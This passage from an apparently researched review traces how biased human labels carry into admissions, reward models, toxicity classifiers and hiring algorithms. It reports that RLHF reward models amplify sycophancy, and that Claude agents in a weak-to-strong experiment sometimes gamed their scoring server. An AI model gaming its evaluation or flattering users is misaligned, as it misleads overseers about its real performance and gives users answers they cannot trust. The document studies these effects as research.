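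This bias is more complicated than the flat deduction in the admissions experiment. Participants often wrongly failed students who studied for less than two hours or drank a lot, and most of those students were boys. Among the heavy drinkers who took the exam, 34 percent of the boys and 37 percent of the girls were wrongly labeled as failing. So part of the disadvantage for boys came from harsh judgments about habits that were more common among them. A model could learn those judgments without any information about sex.

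Lenders trained models on the biased labels using four remedies and tested the models against the exam results. One remedy, called massaging, changes the labels of borderline students, and another retrains the model repeatedly with different penalties for errors. When set to equalise the pass rates of boys and girls, these two remedies brought the rates closer together but made the models less accurate than models trained without a remedy. More boys passed, but often not the ones who deserved to. When Lenders tested the same models against the biased labels, both remedies appeared to work well.

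A remedy called situation testing gave better results with one type of model. It looks for students whose labels differ from those of similar students of the other sex, and corrects those labels before training. Because its success depended on the type of model and the dataset had only 856 records, the remedies may rank differently elsewhere.

The labels are also only partly human judgments. The ranking method changes the labels of only the top two and bottom two students in each group. The four in the middle keep their real exam results, so half of the "biased" labels are correct by construction. The participants came from social media and survey exchange sites, and experienced teachers might have made different mistakes. The exam results can also be questioned, because some families can pay for private lessons. Lenders treats them as fair only in the sense that everyone had the chance to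 sit the exam.

Paired labels are still rare. Adriaensen and colleagues used another example, CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with both original and cleaned labels. When they trained models to detect whether a person's mouth was slightly open, the one trained on the cleaned labels scored about 10 percent higher on F1, a measure that counts both missed and false detections, than the one trained on the originals. Their method recovered part of this difference using the original labels. It worked much better when they allowed the errors to depend on smiling, high cheekbones and blurriness together than when they allowed for only one of these.

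## Language models trained on raters' preferences

Chatbot developers collect human judgments as comparisons, in which a rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the one that seems better. This choice is a decision label, and the target is how good each answer really is, for example whether it is correct and useful. Raters can be biased towards a kind of answer as well as a group of people. They may pick the longer answer, or the one that agrees with the user, when it is no better than the other.

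### How comparisons become a reward

Developers first fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score. They usually assume that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula,

P(a rater prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])),

where x is the question, y and y′ are the answers, and r is the reward. Fitting adjusts r until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. If two answers have the same reward, each wins half of the time. An answer with a reward one point higher wins 73 percent of the time.

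Suppose only one of two otherwise equally good answers agrees with the user, and raters choose it 55 percent of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.55/0.45 is about 0.2, so a well-fitted reward model gives agreement a bonus of about 0.2 points.

The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards, while limiting how far it moves from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this training:

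new probability of y ∝ original probability of y × exp(β r(x, y)).

The number β measures how strongly the developer optimises for reward. If the original model agreed with the user half of the time, the bonus of 0.2 has these effects:

| β | Share of answers that agree with the user |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent |
| 1 | 55 percent |
| 5 | 73 percent |
| 10 | 88 percent |
| 20 | 98 percent |

The language model reproduces the raters' preference at β = 1 and amplifies it at higher values of β, even though the reward model has learned that preference exactly.

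The same arithmetic applies to length. If raters choose the longer of two answers 55 percent of the time when it is 100 words longer, a reward that rises in a straight line with length adds 0.2 points per 100 words. Suppose the lengths of the original model's answers follow a bell curve with a mean of 300 words and a standard deviation of 100. At β = 5 the mean rises to 400 words, and at β = 10 to 500. Real reward models don't follow a straight line indefinitely. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that the curve flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and notes that some of the reward for length is deserved because longer answers can contain more information.

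Some developers instead have the model write several answers and keep the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. If half of the model's answers agree with the user and their rewards differ only by a bonus for agreeing, the best of four will agree 94 percent of the time. Even a bonus of 0.01 would have this effect, because best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards.

Answers usually differ in other ways too. Suppose the user has said something false, and the reward for accuracy is 0.5 points. The reward for correcting the user is then 0.3 points higher than for agreeing, and at β = 5 the share of agreeing answers falls from 50 to 18 percent. If the raters have the same bias towards agreement but seldom notice the mistake, so that the reward for accuracy is only 0.1 points, the share rises from 50 to 62 percent.

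Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under mild optimisation, sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false belief) increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough to increase it. How strongly raters prefer one answer also matters. If they choose agreement 55 percent of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 5 percent of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.11, and the reward favours correction.

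To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. On those questions, best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring of N answers, made answers more sycophantic as N grew. On the rest, it made them less sycophantic. The researchers told the model which kind of answer to write, so the 30 to 40 percent doesn't measure how often a chatbot agrees with a user's wrong answer.

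They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. To apply it, a developer must be able to detect agreement reliably and know which users are wrong.

### Agreement in the preference data

The suspicion that raters cause sycophancy is not new. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts how Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, in a paper first released in 2023, found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Newer work suggests that this preference is small and varies a lot between data sets. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three collections of human comparisons:

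| Data | Raters chose the more agreeable answer | Both equally agreeable | Raters chose the less agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5 percent | 39.6 percent | 24.9 percent |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4 percent | 51.8 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8 percent | 69.8 percent | 14.3 percent |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59 percent of the time in the first two collections and 52 percent in the third. These figures are close to the 55 percent in the example above, but they don't measure label bias, because users are often right. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer had a win rate 14.2 percentage points above its loss rate when the user had made a valid factual claim, and 23.4 points above when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships.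 For the same kind of invalid claim, the difference was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. The 23.4-point difference is the best evidence of bias here, but the HH-RLHF and Community Alignment results show that this bias isn't a fixed feature of human raters.

*ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

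Ratings can also fail to reflect how an answer affects the reader. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either did or didn't affirm their actions. Those who talked to the affirming AI rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality. They were also more convinced that they had been right, and 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. Training a model on these ratings would reward the affirming answers.

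OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but the users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI released it. Because users' approval was part of both the training and the test, the test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy.

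Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rewards from a judge that followed written criteria. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make the judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, they trained one model with criteria that emphasised it and another with criteria that emphasised its opposite. The first group of models wrongly agreed with users 0.34 percentage points more often than the second after 10 training steps, and 2.95 points more often after 1,000. Emphasising randomly chosen values increased wrong agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. The growing gap shows that training gradually passes on the judge's preference. It doesn't show that the models became more biased than the judge, because they weren't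 measured on the same scale.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes an AI judge whose principles explicitly discouraged sycophancy. A reward model fitted to the judge's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The model was a weighted sum of named behaviours, so the researchers could see the problem and fit another version in which undesirable behaviours couldn't have positive weights.

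### Length, confidence and flattery in reward models

Most reward models don't have weights that a developer can read, so researchers test them by changing one feature of an answer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models this way, using only questions for which a model had already given the correct answer the highest reward. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user, the models favoured that suggestion 24 to 63 percent of the time.

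All five models also gave higher rewards to wrong answers stated plainly than to the same answers introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the researchers added a similar hedge to the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent.

To test for length bias, they had a language model stretch correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to an average of 477. An older reward model did no better than chance at choosing between right and wrong answers of normal length, but it often chose the right answer when that answer was much longer. Several newer models were more likely to reject a correct answer if it was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

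Fein and colleagues reduced the length and confidence biases by removing a single direction from a model's internal representation of the answer. This didn't work for sycophancy. Any change that made a model agree less with mistaken users also made it agree less with users who were right, or had other drawbacks. Biases can also be linked. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which language models optimised to exploit a reward model's length bias also became more sycophantic, and the other way round.

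Fein and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the same answers, so their results don't show whether reward models are more biased than people. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues made that comparison in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). They rewrote answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and for each feature had three people judge each of 100 pairs of answers. Reward models favoured jargon and vagueness much more often than people did, but favoured flattery about as often. AI judges such as GPT-4o chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people.

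The results for lists show why it is important to compare people and models on the same pairs. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models chose the answer with a list 89.5 percent of the time, and people chose it about as often. In the models' training data, raters had chosen the answer with a list 65.5 percent of the time when only one answer had one. Comparing the models' choices only with that figure would suggest that the models had amplified the raters' preference for lists.

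Even the excess for jargon doesn't necessarily mean that the reward models learned too strong a preference. In the training data, when only one answer had jargon, raters chose it 54.4 percent of the time. A reward model that learned this perfectly would give jargon a bonus of about 0.18 points. It would then give the answer with jargon a higher reward every time two answers differed only in jargon, and Bharadwaj and colleagues counted even the smallest difference in reward as a preference. The same effect occurs in the yes-or-no decisions discussed earlier. It still matters in practice, because best-of-N also picks the answer with the highest reward, however small the difference.

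Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the bias by adding training examples that ranked a good answer above a rewritten, biased one. The reward models then agreed with people more often about vagueness and jargon. For flattery, disagreement with people rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent, because the original models had already favoured flattery slightly less than people did and the correction made them favour it even less.

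### Dialect in toxicity labels

Raters can also be biased against the way some people write. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for toxic language. They used the words in each tweet to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the other.

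The correlations alone could reflect real differences between the tweets. To check, the researchers asked new groups of workers to rate 1,351 tweets, and told some of them which dialect a tweet was probably in. When workers had this information, the average rating of whether an African American English tweet could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tweets were the same, so at least part of the original rating depended on what the rater knew about the dialect.

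Sap and colleagues then trained classifiers on the original labels. One of them flagged 46.3 percent of the African American English tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0 percent for white-aligned English. This gap may reflect how few of the African American English tweets lacked the "offensive" label, rather than a classifier far more biased than its annotators. The classifier was right about 94.3 percent of all the African American English tweets in the test, so false alarms made up at most 5.7 percent of them. Since it flagged 46.3 percent of the tweets without the "offensive" label, at most about 12 percent of all these tweets lacked it. The collection's creators had started with terms from a hate speech database, which may help explain why so few were inoffensive. When about 88 percent or more of the examples in a dialect have the same label, a classifier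 that is unsure will usually predict that label. To find out whether the classifier amplified the bias, one would have to compare the share of tweets it flagged with the share the annotators flagged, separately for each dialect.

The classifier repeated the pattern on a separate collection of tweets. It gave African American English tweets an average probability of 38.7 percent of being offensive, against 18.5 percent for white-aligned ones. This is evidence of bias if, as the researchers assumed, tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average.

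*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes two later studies. In 2019, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same direction of bias in classifiers trained on five data sets. In a 2022 study, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

The evidence on reward models is weaker. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 of them on answers in mainstream English and on versions that software had converted into African American Language, their term for the dialect. The models' accuracy in predicting which answer was preferred was four percentage points lower on average for the converted texts, and all 17 gave higher rewards to the mainstream versions. But speakers of the dialect had rated similar conversions only 3 out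 of 5 for naturalness, so the models may have been penalising awkward text. When Mire and colleagues used pairs written by people, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language, and two showed no significant difference. (They had to present these texts without a question, which is not how reward models normally work.)

### The claim that language models amplify human bias

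In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) claim much more broadly that studies typically find effects in language models' outputs are exaggerated relative to both the training data and the people who produced it. They cite five papers.

These papers don't support such a general statement. One is about image generators. Of those about language models, only the paper by Cheung, Maier and Lieder has "amplification" in its title, and it concerns moral decisions. The titles of two others describe the models' biases as humanlike or "like humans". The fifth found that models make racist judgments about speakers of African American English. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe the stereotypes behind those judgments as more negative than anything people today willingly say. But people may hold prejudices they don't admit to, so this doesn't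 show that the models are more prejudiced than people.

A model that is more biased than the people in a survey may not be more biased than its training data. It might have learned all of its bias from texts that were older or more prejudiced than today's survey participants. The study by Cheng and colleagues has a similar limitation. They found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions about 50 percent more often than humans did, but the human answers came from Reddit and advice columnists, not from the raters who helped train the models.

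In their face experiment, Glickman and Sharot compared a network with the people who had labelled its data and found that the network amplified the labellers' bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the result for reward models depends on the feature. Marin-Llobet and colleagues may be right about some biases, and they cite models that developed biases towards invented groups, which the models can't have copied from people. Amplification still needs to be measured in each case.

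### Strong students of weak supervisors

Like Goldberg's formulas for clinicians, a language model can outperform the supervisor that labelled its training data. In 2023, researchers trained a GPT-4-level model on labels from a much weaker GPT-2-level model, and the stronger model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three common explanations: the stronger model can represent more than the weaker one, its training discourages complicated fits, or its training stops before it learns the weaker model's mistakes.

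Theorists have linked the improvement to how much the student disagrees with its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives an earlier result in this form:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε).

The misfit measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's labels after training, and ε is a remainder. If the teacher's error is 5, the misfit is 2 and ε is zero, the student's error is at most 3. Such results often assume that the student can represent the truth, in which case the part of the teacher's labels that it can't fit must be error.

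Random mistakes largely average out, but a student that can represent a systematic mistake will learn it if trained for long enough. A stronger model can make this worse because it is better at recognising a dialect or a user's opinion. Suppose a supervisor answers 80 percent of questions correctly, makes random mistakes on 10 percent, and sides with a mistaken user on the other 10 percent. A student that learns everything except the random mistakes will answer 90 percent of questions correctly and side with the mistaken user as often as its supervisor does.

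A developer can't always tell which kind of error the student has learned. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the questions, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are identical and only the true answers differ. A student's mean squared error is 3 points lower than its supervisor's in one world and 1 point higher in the other. A developer needs some true labels to distinguish the two worlds. The number of labels depends on which differences between the supervisors' students remain unresolved, and it needn't grow with the size of the student.

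*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses training data in which a group feature misleadingly predicts the answer. If each group makes up the same share of the student's training data as of the teacher's, one component of the student's error is guaranteed to be no larger than the teacher's. A developer who collects new data with a different mix of groups can't rely on that guarantee.

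AI agents produced the strongest recent result. Anthropic had a model with 0.5 billion parameters supervise one with 4 billion, and measured the share of the performance gap between them that the student recovered. A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it reached its full ability. Two human researchers spent seven days refining existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, costing about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

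This is a large improvement, but it may not carry over to other settings. The Decoder reported that the gain vanished in production. The agents could also submit their ideas to a server that scored how much of the gap they had closed, and Anthropic noted that they had sometimes gamed the score in unexpected ways. Calculating that score requires correct answers, which a developer with only biased human judgments doesn't have.

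## Hiring algorithms compared with the recruiters they learned from

An employer can test a hiring algorithm against its own recruiters by interviewing candidates whom the algorithm selects and the recruiters would reject. Cowgill ran this test at a large multinational company, where a conventional algorithm trained on past hiring selected good candidates whom the recruiters had passed over. At the Fortune 500 company described earlier, Li and colleagues found that a conventional algorithm would have cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half.

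### What inconsistent recruiters reveal

Cowgill's trial tested a theory, which Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, sets out with proofs. A recruiter has one interview to give and two candidates. The type 1 candidate would pass with probability p₁, and the type 0 candidate with a lower probability, p₀. The recruiter gets a reward r if the chosen candidate passes, but also a private payoff b from choosing type 0. Each decision also depends on a random shock, η, which averages zero and stands for influences such as the recruiter's mood or the weather. The recruiter picks type 1 if

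r p₁ + η > r p₀ + b.

Let q be the share of decisions in which this happens. Cowgill considers only recruiters biased enough that q is at most one half.

An engineer then trains an algorithm on the firm's records, which show each candidate's type and whether they got an offer, but not who had an interview. Candidates whom the recruiter turned away therefore count as failures, a choice of label that tends to pass on bias. With enough data, the algorithm predicts a success rate of q p₁ for type 1 and (1 − q) p₀ for type 0. It then picks the type with the higher prediction every time, so it picks type 1 only if

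q > p₀ / (p₀ + p₁).

Suppose 60 percent of type 1 candidates would pass and 30 percent of type 0 candidates. The threshold is then one-third:

| How often the recruiter picks type 1 | Prediction for type 1 | Prediction for type 0 | Pass rate of the recruiter's picks | Pass rate of the algorithm's picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 percent | 30 percent | 30 percent | 30 percent |
| 20 percent of the time | 12 percent | 24 percent | 36 percent | 30 percent |
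| 40 percent of the time | 24 percent | 18 percent | 42 percent | 60 percent |
| 50 percent of the time | 30 percent | 15 percent | 45 percent | 60 percent |

If a recruiter never picks type 1 candidates, there is no evidence of how well they do, and the algorithm copies the bias exactly. An inconsistent recruiter interviews some of them on a whim, which works like an accidental experiment. If the recruiter picks them 20 percent of the time, there are too few interviews to outweigh all the rejections recorded as failures. The algorithm then makes the bias worse because it chooses consistently, so type 1 candidates go from a 20 percent chance of an interview to none. At 40 percent, the evidence is strong enough that the algorithm picks type 1 every time.

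Even then, the algorithm underrates type 1. If the recruiter picks type 1 candidates 40 percent of the time, the algorithm predicts that they are a third more likely to succeed than type 0 candidates, when they are twice as likely. This error would matter if the firm also had to weigh a candidate's type against other qualifications. The predicted ratio is correct only if the recruiter picks each type half of the time, in effect at random.

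The theory predicts a worse result when the groups are equally good. The threshold is then one half, so even a recruiter's slight preference for type 0 produces an algorithm that always picks type 0. If the pass rates are 32 percent for type 1 and 30 percent for type 0, the recruiter must pick type 1 more than 48 percent of the time for the algorithm to pick type 1.

Cowgill concludes that a little noise is enough to correct the worst mistakes, which is right when the rejected type is much better. His formula implies that the algorithm needs more noise when the recruiters are more biased, although he writes that it needs less. With the 60 and 30 percent pass rates, a reward of 1, and shocks that follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of the shocks must exceed about 0.46 if b is 0.5, and about 1.16 if b is 0.8.

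Most of this model's problems come from counting rejected candidates as failures. If the firm had recorded who was interviewed and trained only on those people, the algorithm would learn p₁ and p₀ correctly as long as there was any noise at all. This is because Cowgill assumes that recruiters see nothing useful beyond what is in the data, while Rambachan and Roth's reversal depends on recruiters seeing useful information that the data lack.

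### A trial with software engineers

About 40,000 people applied for a software engineering job at one of the company's locations during Cowgill's trial. The company had already trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand past applications for the position. It used the education, employers, skills and wording on each résumé, but not names or demographic data. The label was whether the applicant got an offer, so people who were never interviewed counted as failures, as in the theory.

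The algorithm gave about 800 applicants at least a 10 percent chance of an offer. A random half of them got an interview automatically, and the other half went through the usual screening. The screeners didn't know what the algorithm had recommended, and the interviewers didn't know how each applicant had been selected. The screeners chose about 50 percent of their half, while about 80 percent of the other half had an interview. About 20 percent of each half withdrew. The extra interviews went to people the screeners would have rejected, most often for a lack of qualifications.

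Cowgill estimated the pass rate for these people by dividing the extra offers by the extra interviews. It was about 37 percent, which implies that the automatic interviews raised the share of the group with an offer by about 11 percentage points.

The headline figures are harder to interpret. The paper reports that these candidates were 14 percent more likely to pass and get an offer, and 18 percent more likely to accept one. According to the introduction, the 14 percent is a comparison with candidates whom both the algorithm and the screeners chose. If it is a relative difference, about 32 percent of that group passed, and if it means percentage points, 23 percent did. The results section of the 2020 draft has "X%" where the comparison figures should be. It reports an acceptance rate of 87 percent, about 15 percent above the control group rather than 18.

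Cowgill writes that the relevant benchmark for most questions is the candidates whom only the humans chose, but the 14 percent figure uses a different comparison group. The figure also implies that, among the algorithm's picks, those whom screeners approved did worse than those they rejected. Yet Cowgill also found that screeners' ratings gave some indication of which of the algorithm's picks would pass, though they added nothing to the algorithm's own score. Those screeners knew what the algorithm had recommended, which might explain the discrepancy.

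None of this affects the finding that 37 percent of the candidates whom the screeners would have rejected passed an interview with employees who didn't know the candidates' history. The algorithm was more selective than the screeners, which could have exaggerated its advantage, but Cowgill reports that the advantage was clearer when he limited both to the same number of interviews.

Cowgill's most important claim for research on bias is that the gains came from non-traditional candidates, including women, racial minorities, graduates of less selective colleges, and people without a referral or previous experience. The effects were strongest for candidates whom screeners rarely chose but judged inconsistently, as the theory predicts. These results are the least documented part of the study. The abstract and introduction state them, but in the 2020 draft the sections on differences between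 candidates and on the role of noise have headings and no text. Cowgill (2023) still listed the study as a working paper.

The algorithm's advantage seems to have come partly from personal qualities that people usually expect humans to judge better. Interviewers rated the candidates it picked higher on cultural fit and leadership, but not on general aptitude. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) also reports signs that AI detects soft skills and potential that human recruiters overlook. Cowgill estimates that a linear formula with a few variables could deliver 70 to 90 percent of the algorithm's benefit, although finding the right weights might require the larger model first.

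### An algorithm that explores

A firm can deliberately interview people it knows little about instead of relying on recruiters' judgment. Li and colleagues designed an algorithm that selects such people and compared it with a conventional one, using 88,666 applications from 2016 to 2019.

They trained the conventional model to predict whom the company would hire, using data on 2,617 people it had interviewed in 2016 and 2017. They then had the model select as many of the later applicants as the recruiters had. After every 100 applicants, they retrained it with any new results.

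The exploring model starts from the same predictions but adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × √[(x − x̄)′ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)].

Here x lists the applicant's characteristics and x̄ their averages. The matrix V grows as the firm interviews more people, and grows faster for characteristics that vary more among those people. The bonus is therefore large for applicants who are unusual in ways the firm has seldom seen.

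For example, suppose the only characteristic is a theatre degree, and 50 of 1,000 past interviewees had one. An applicant with the degree gets a bonus of about 27 percentage points, and one without it gets about 1 point. After 10,000 interviews with the same proportion of theatre graduates, their bonus falls to about 9 points. If theatre graduates turn out to be poor hires, the predictions for them also fall and the model stops choosing them.

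| | Recruiters | Conventional model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of those selected whom the company would hire | 10 percent | 32 percent | 27 percent |
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4 percent | 4.2 percent | 24.3 percent |
| Women's share of those selected | 34 percent | 41 percent | 38 percent |

About 13 percent of applicants were Black or Hispanic, and 33 percent were women.

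The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because neither model was used to choose interviewees. If a model selected someone whom the company hadn't interviewed, Li and colleagues inferred the result from interviewees with similar records. This works if recruiters weren't using helpful information missing from the data, and the earlier comparison of strict and lenient screeners suggests that they weren't. Direct evidence from actual interviewees also supports the estimates. The researchers ranked these people by the conventional model and by a model of the recruiters' choices. The company had hired 17 to 20 percent of those ranked near the top only by the conventional model, and 5 to 8 percent of those ranked near the top only by the model of the recruiters.

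When two applicants are equally promising, the exploring model gives the higher score to the one with the more unusual record, but it does not favour minorities as such. When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from the model, the Black and Hispanic share of its selections fell from 24 to 14 percent, still above the recruiters' figure. The Asian share rose from 43 to 63 percent because the model no longer scored applicants as more typical for being Asian, which is common in this pool. In simulations where the quality of minority applicants fell, the exploring model chose far fewer of them.

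Li and colleagues also tested a quota, which did worse. They made the conventional model's selections match the demographics of each batch of 100 applicants, and the estimated hiring rate dropped to about 10 percent. The model had to select roughly one Black or Hispanic applicant per batch, even if a batch had several strong ones or none. A quota applied over a longer period might reduce the hiring rate less.

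The 24.3 percent may be higher than a working system would produce over time. The researchers could update the model only with people whom the recruiters had also interviewed, so it learned slowly and its bonuses stayed large for longer. They found no clear sign of learning in either model over the 16 months. The evidence for the learning benefits of exploration comes from simulations, in which the exploring model detected an improvement in one group's quality sooner than the conventional model did.

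### Why the two studies differ

Both studies found that conventional algorithms chose better candidates than recruiters did, and both found gains for women, but their results for racial minorities differed. The choice of label can't easily explain that difference, because Cowgill's company used the label more likely to pass on the recruiters' bias, while Li and colleagues avoided it.

A more likely explanation is what happened after the interviews. At the Fortune 500 company, Black and Hispanic people made up less than 5 percent of hires. If they were always about 9.4 percent of interviewees, the company hired them at roughly half the average rate, and a model that predicts hiring will learn this pattern. Black and Hispanic applicants turning down offers doesn't seem to be the main reason, because when the researchers predicted offers instead of hires, even fewer of the applicants the conventional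 model chose were Black or Hispanic, under 2 percent.

The models also had different inputs. Li and colleagues gave theirs race, ethnicity and gender, along with broad categories such as type of degree. Cowgill's algorithm had no demographic data but used over a million variables from the résumés, so it could find strengths in an unusual résumé that broad categories would miss. It was also trained on far more examples. At the hiring rates above, the first training data for Li and colleagues' model contained only about a dozen successful Black or Hispanic candidates.

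These are guesses, since the studies also covered different jobs and companies. Hiding race from the conventional model would test one of these guesses, but Li and colleagues report that experiment only for the exploring model.

### Interview results are judgments too

In both studies, "better candidates" mostly means people the company's interviewers approved. At the Fortune 500 company, the hiring team graded candidates on technical skills, communication and cultural fit, then voted. If interviewers undervalue a group, an algorithm that predicts their votes more accurately will undervalue it too.

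Cowgill added this to his theory by supposing that the firm discounts the successes of type 1 candidates by a fraction δ. The algorithm then picks type 1 only if

q p₁ (1 − δ) > (1 − q) p₀.

In the earlier example, with a recruiter who picks type 1 in 40 percent of cases, any discount above 25 percent makes the algorithm switch back to type 0. Above 50 percent, no amount of inconsistency in the recruiter's choices helps. The general limit is (p₁ − p₀)/p₁. (Cowgill's paper prints a plus sign in place of the minus, but the minus follows from the inequality.)

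Measures of job performance offer a partial check. In Cowgill's trial, the hires whom screeners would have rejected were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added and deleted per day. That measure is crude, but it doesn't depend on an interviewer's impression. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 296 people in their training data. Higher scores from both of their models tended to go with better ratings, while the recruiters' preferences didn't. However, the ratings came from managers, so they are also human judgments.

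### Amazon's résumé tool

The best-known case of a biased hiring algorithm did not include a comparison between the algorithm and the recruiters it learned from. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had scrapped an experimental recruiting tool that was biased against women. Li and colleagues write that the tool penalised résumés containing the term "women's", as in "captain of women's crew team".

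The usual explanation is that Amazon had favoured men in the past and the tool learned to do the same. But the penalty could also have come from missing inputs. For example, recruiters might have fairly valued some technical experience that more of the male applicants had and that the tool couldn't read from a résumé. Amazon's developers could have tested this by adding the missing facts and checking whether the penalty shrank, as Isley and colleagues did with their admissions model.

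We can't tell from either explanation whether women would have done worse with the tool than with Amazon's recruiters. Suppose recruiters interviewed 20 percent of men and 10 percent of equally qualified women, and a tool chose 16 percent of the men and 14 percent of the women. The tool would still penalise women, but it would reduce the gap from ten percentage points to two. Cowgill found a similar pattern in his trial, where using the algorithm often helped candidates with characteristics it penalised or hurt those with characteristics it favoured.

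### Reviewers who follow the recommendation

Employers often keep a person in the process to catch an algorithm's mistakes. In Cowgill's trial, screeners who didn't know about the algorithm's recommendations agreed with 60 percent of its picks, excluding candidates who had withdrawn, while screeners who did know agreed with 85 percent. This deference also makes decisions more consistent, which removes some of the noise that the next algorithm could learn from.

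Following an algorithm can reduce bias if the algorithm is fairer than the reviewer. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) found that evaluators rated female applicants lower than male ones, but that the gap closed when the evaluators saw the applicants' AI scores.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how people choose candidates when the recommendations are biased. They recruited 575 people online and got usable data from 528, most of whom had little or no hiring experience. In each task, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men to interview. Four of the men were qualified, two of them White and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The researchers picked work histories of similar quality for the four qualified men and signalled race through names and memberships. Participants who chose three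 qualified candidates therefore had to favour one group.

Some recommendations were moderately biased, at a level the researchers took from tests of real language models. Others were severely biased and recommended candidates from only one group. For well-paid jobs, the results were:

| Recommendations | How often they favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49 percent |
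| Neutral | 50 percent | 49 percent |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74 percent | 75 percent |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100 percent | 90 percent |
| Moderately biased towards the other group | 26 percent | 25 percent |
| Severely biased towards the other group | 0 percent | 9 percent |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and undid only about a fifth of the severe bias. Results were similar for low-paid jobs. Participants who thought the recommendations were poor still followed them to some extent. For well-paid jobs, recommendations that severely favoured the other group made these participants about 45 percent less likely to favour White candidates than they were without recommendations.

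Participants who took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing seemed to make less stereotyped choices. The shifts were about 13 percent, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

The design probably encouraged people to follow the recommendations. The qualified candidates were about equally good and participants had to leave one out, so a recommendation was an easy way to break the tie. Reviewers might resist more when the algorithm prefers a visibly weaker candidate. Participants did reject the unqualified man in about 85 percent of the tasks, but the algorithm never recommended him.

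## Home appraisals compared with prices, models and paired visits

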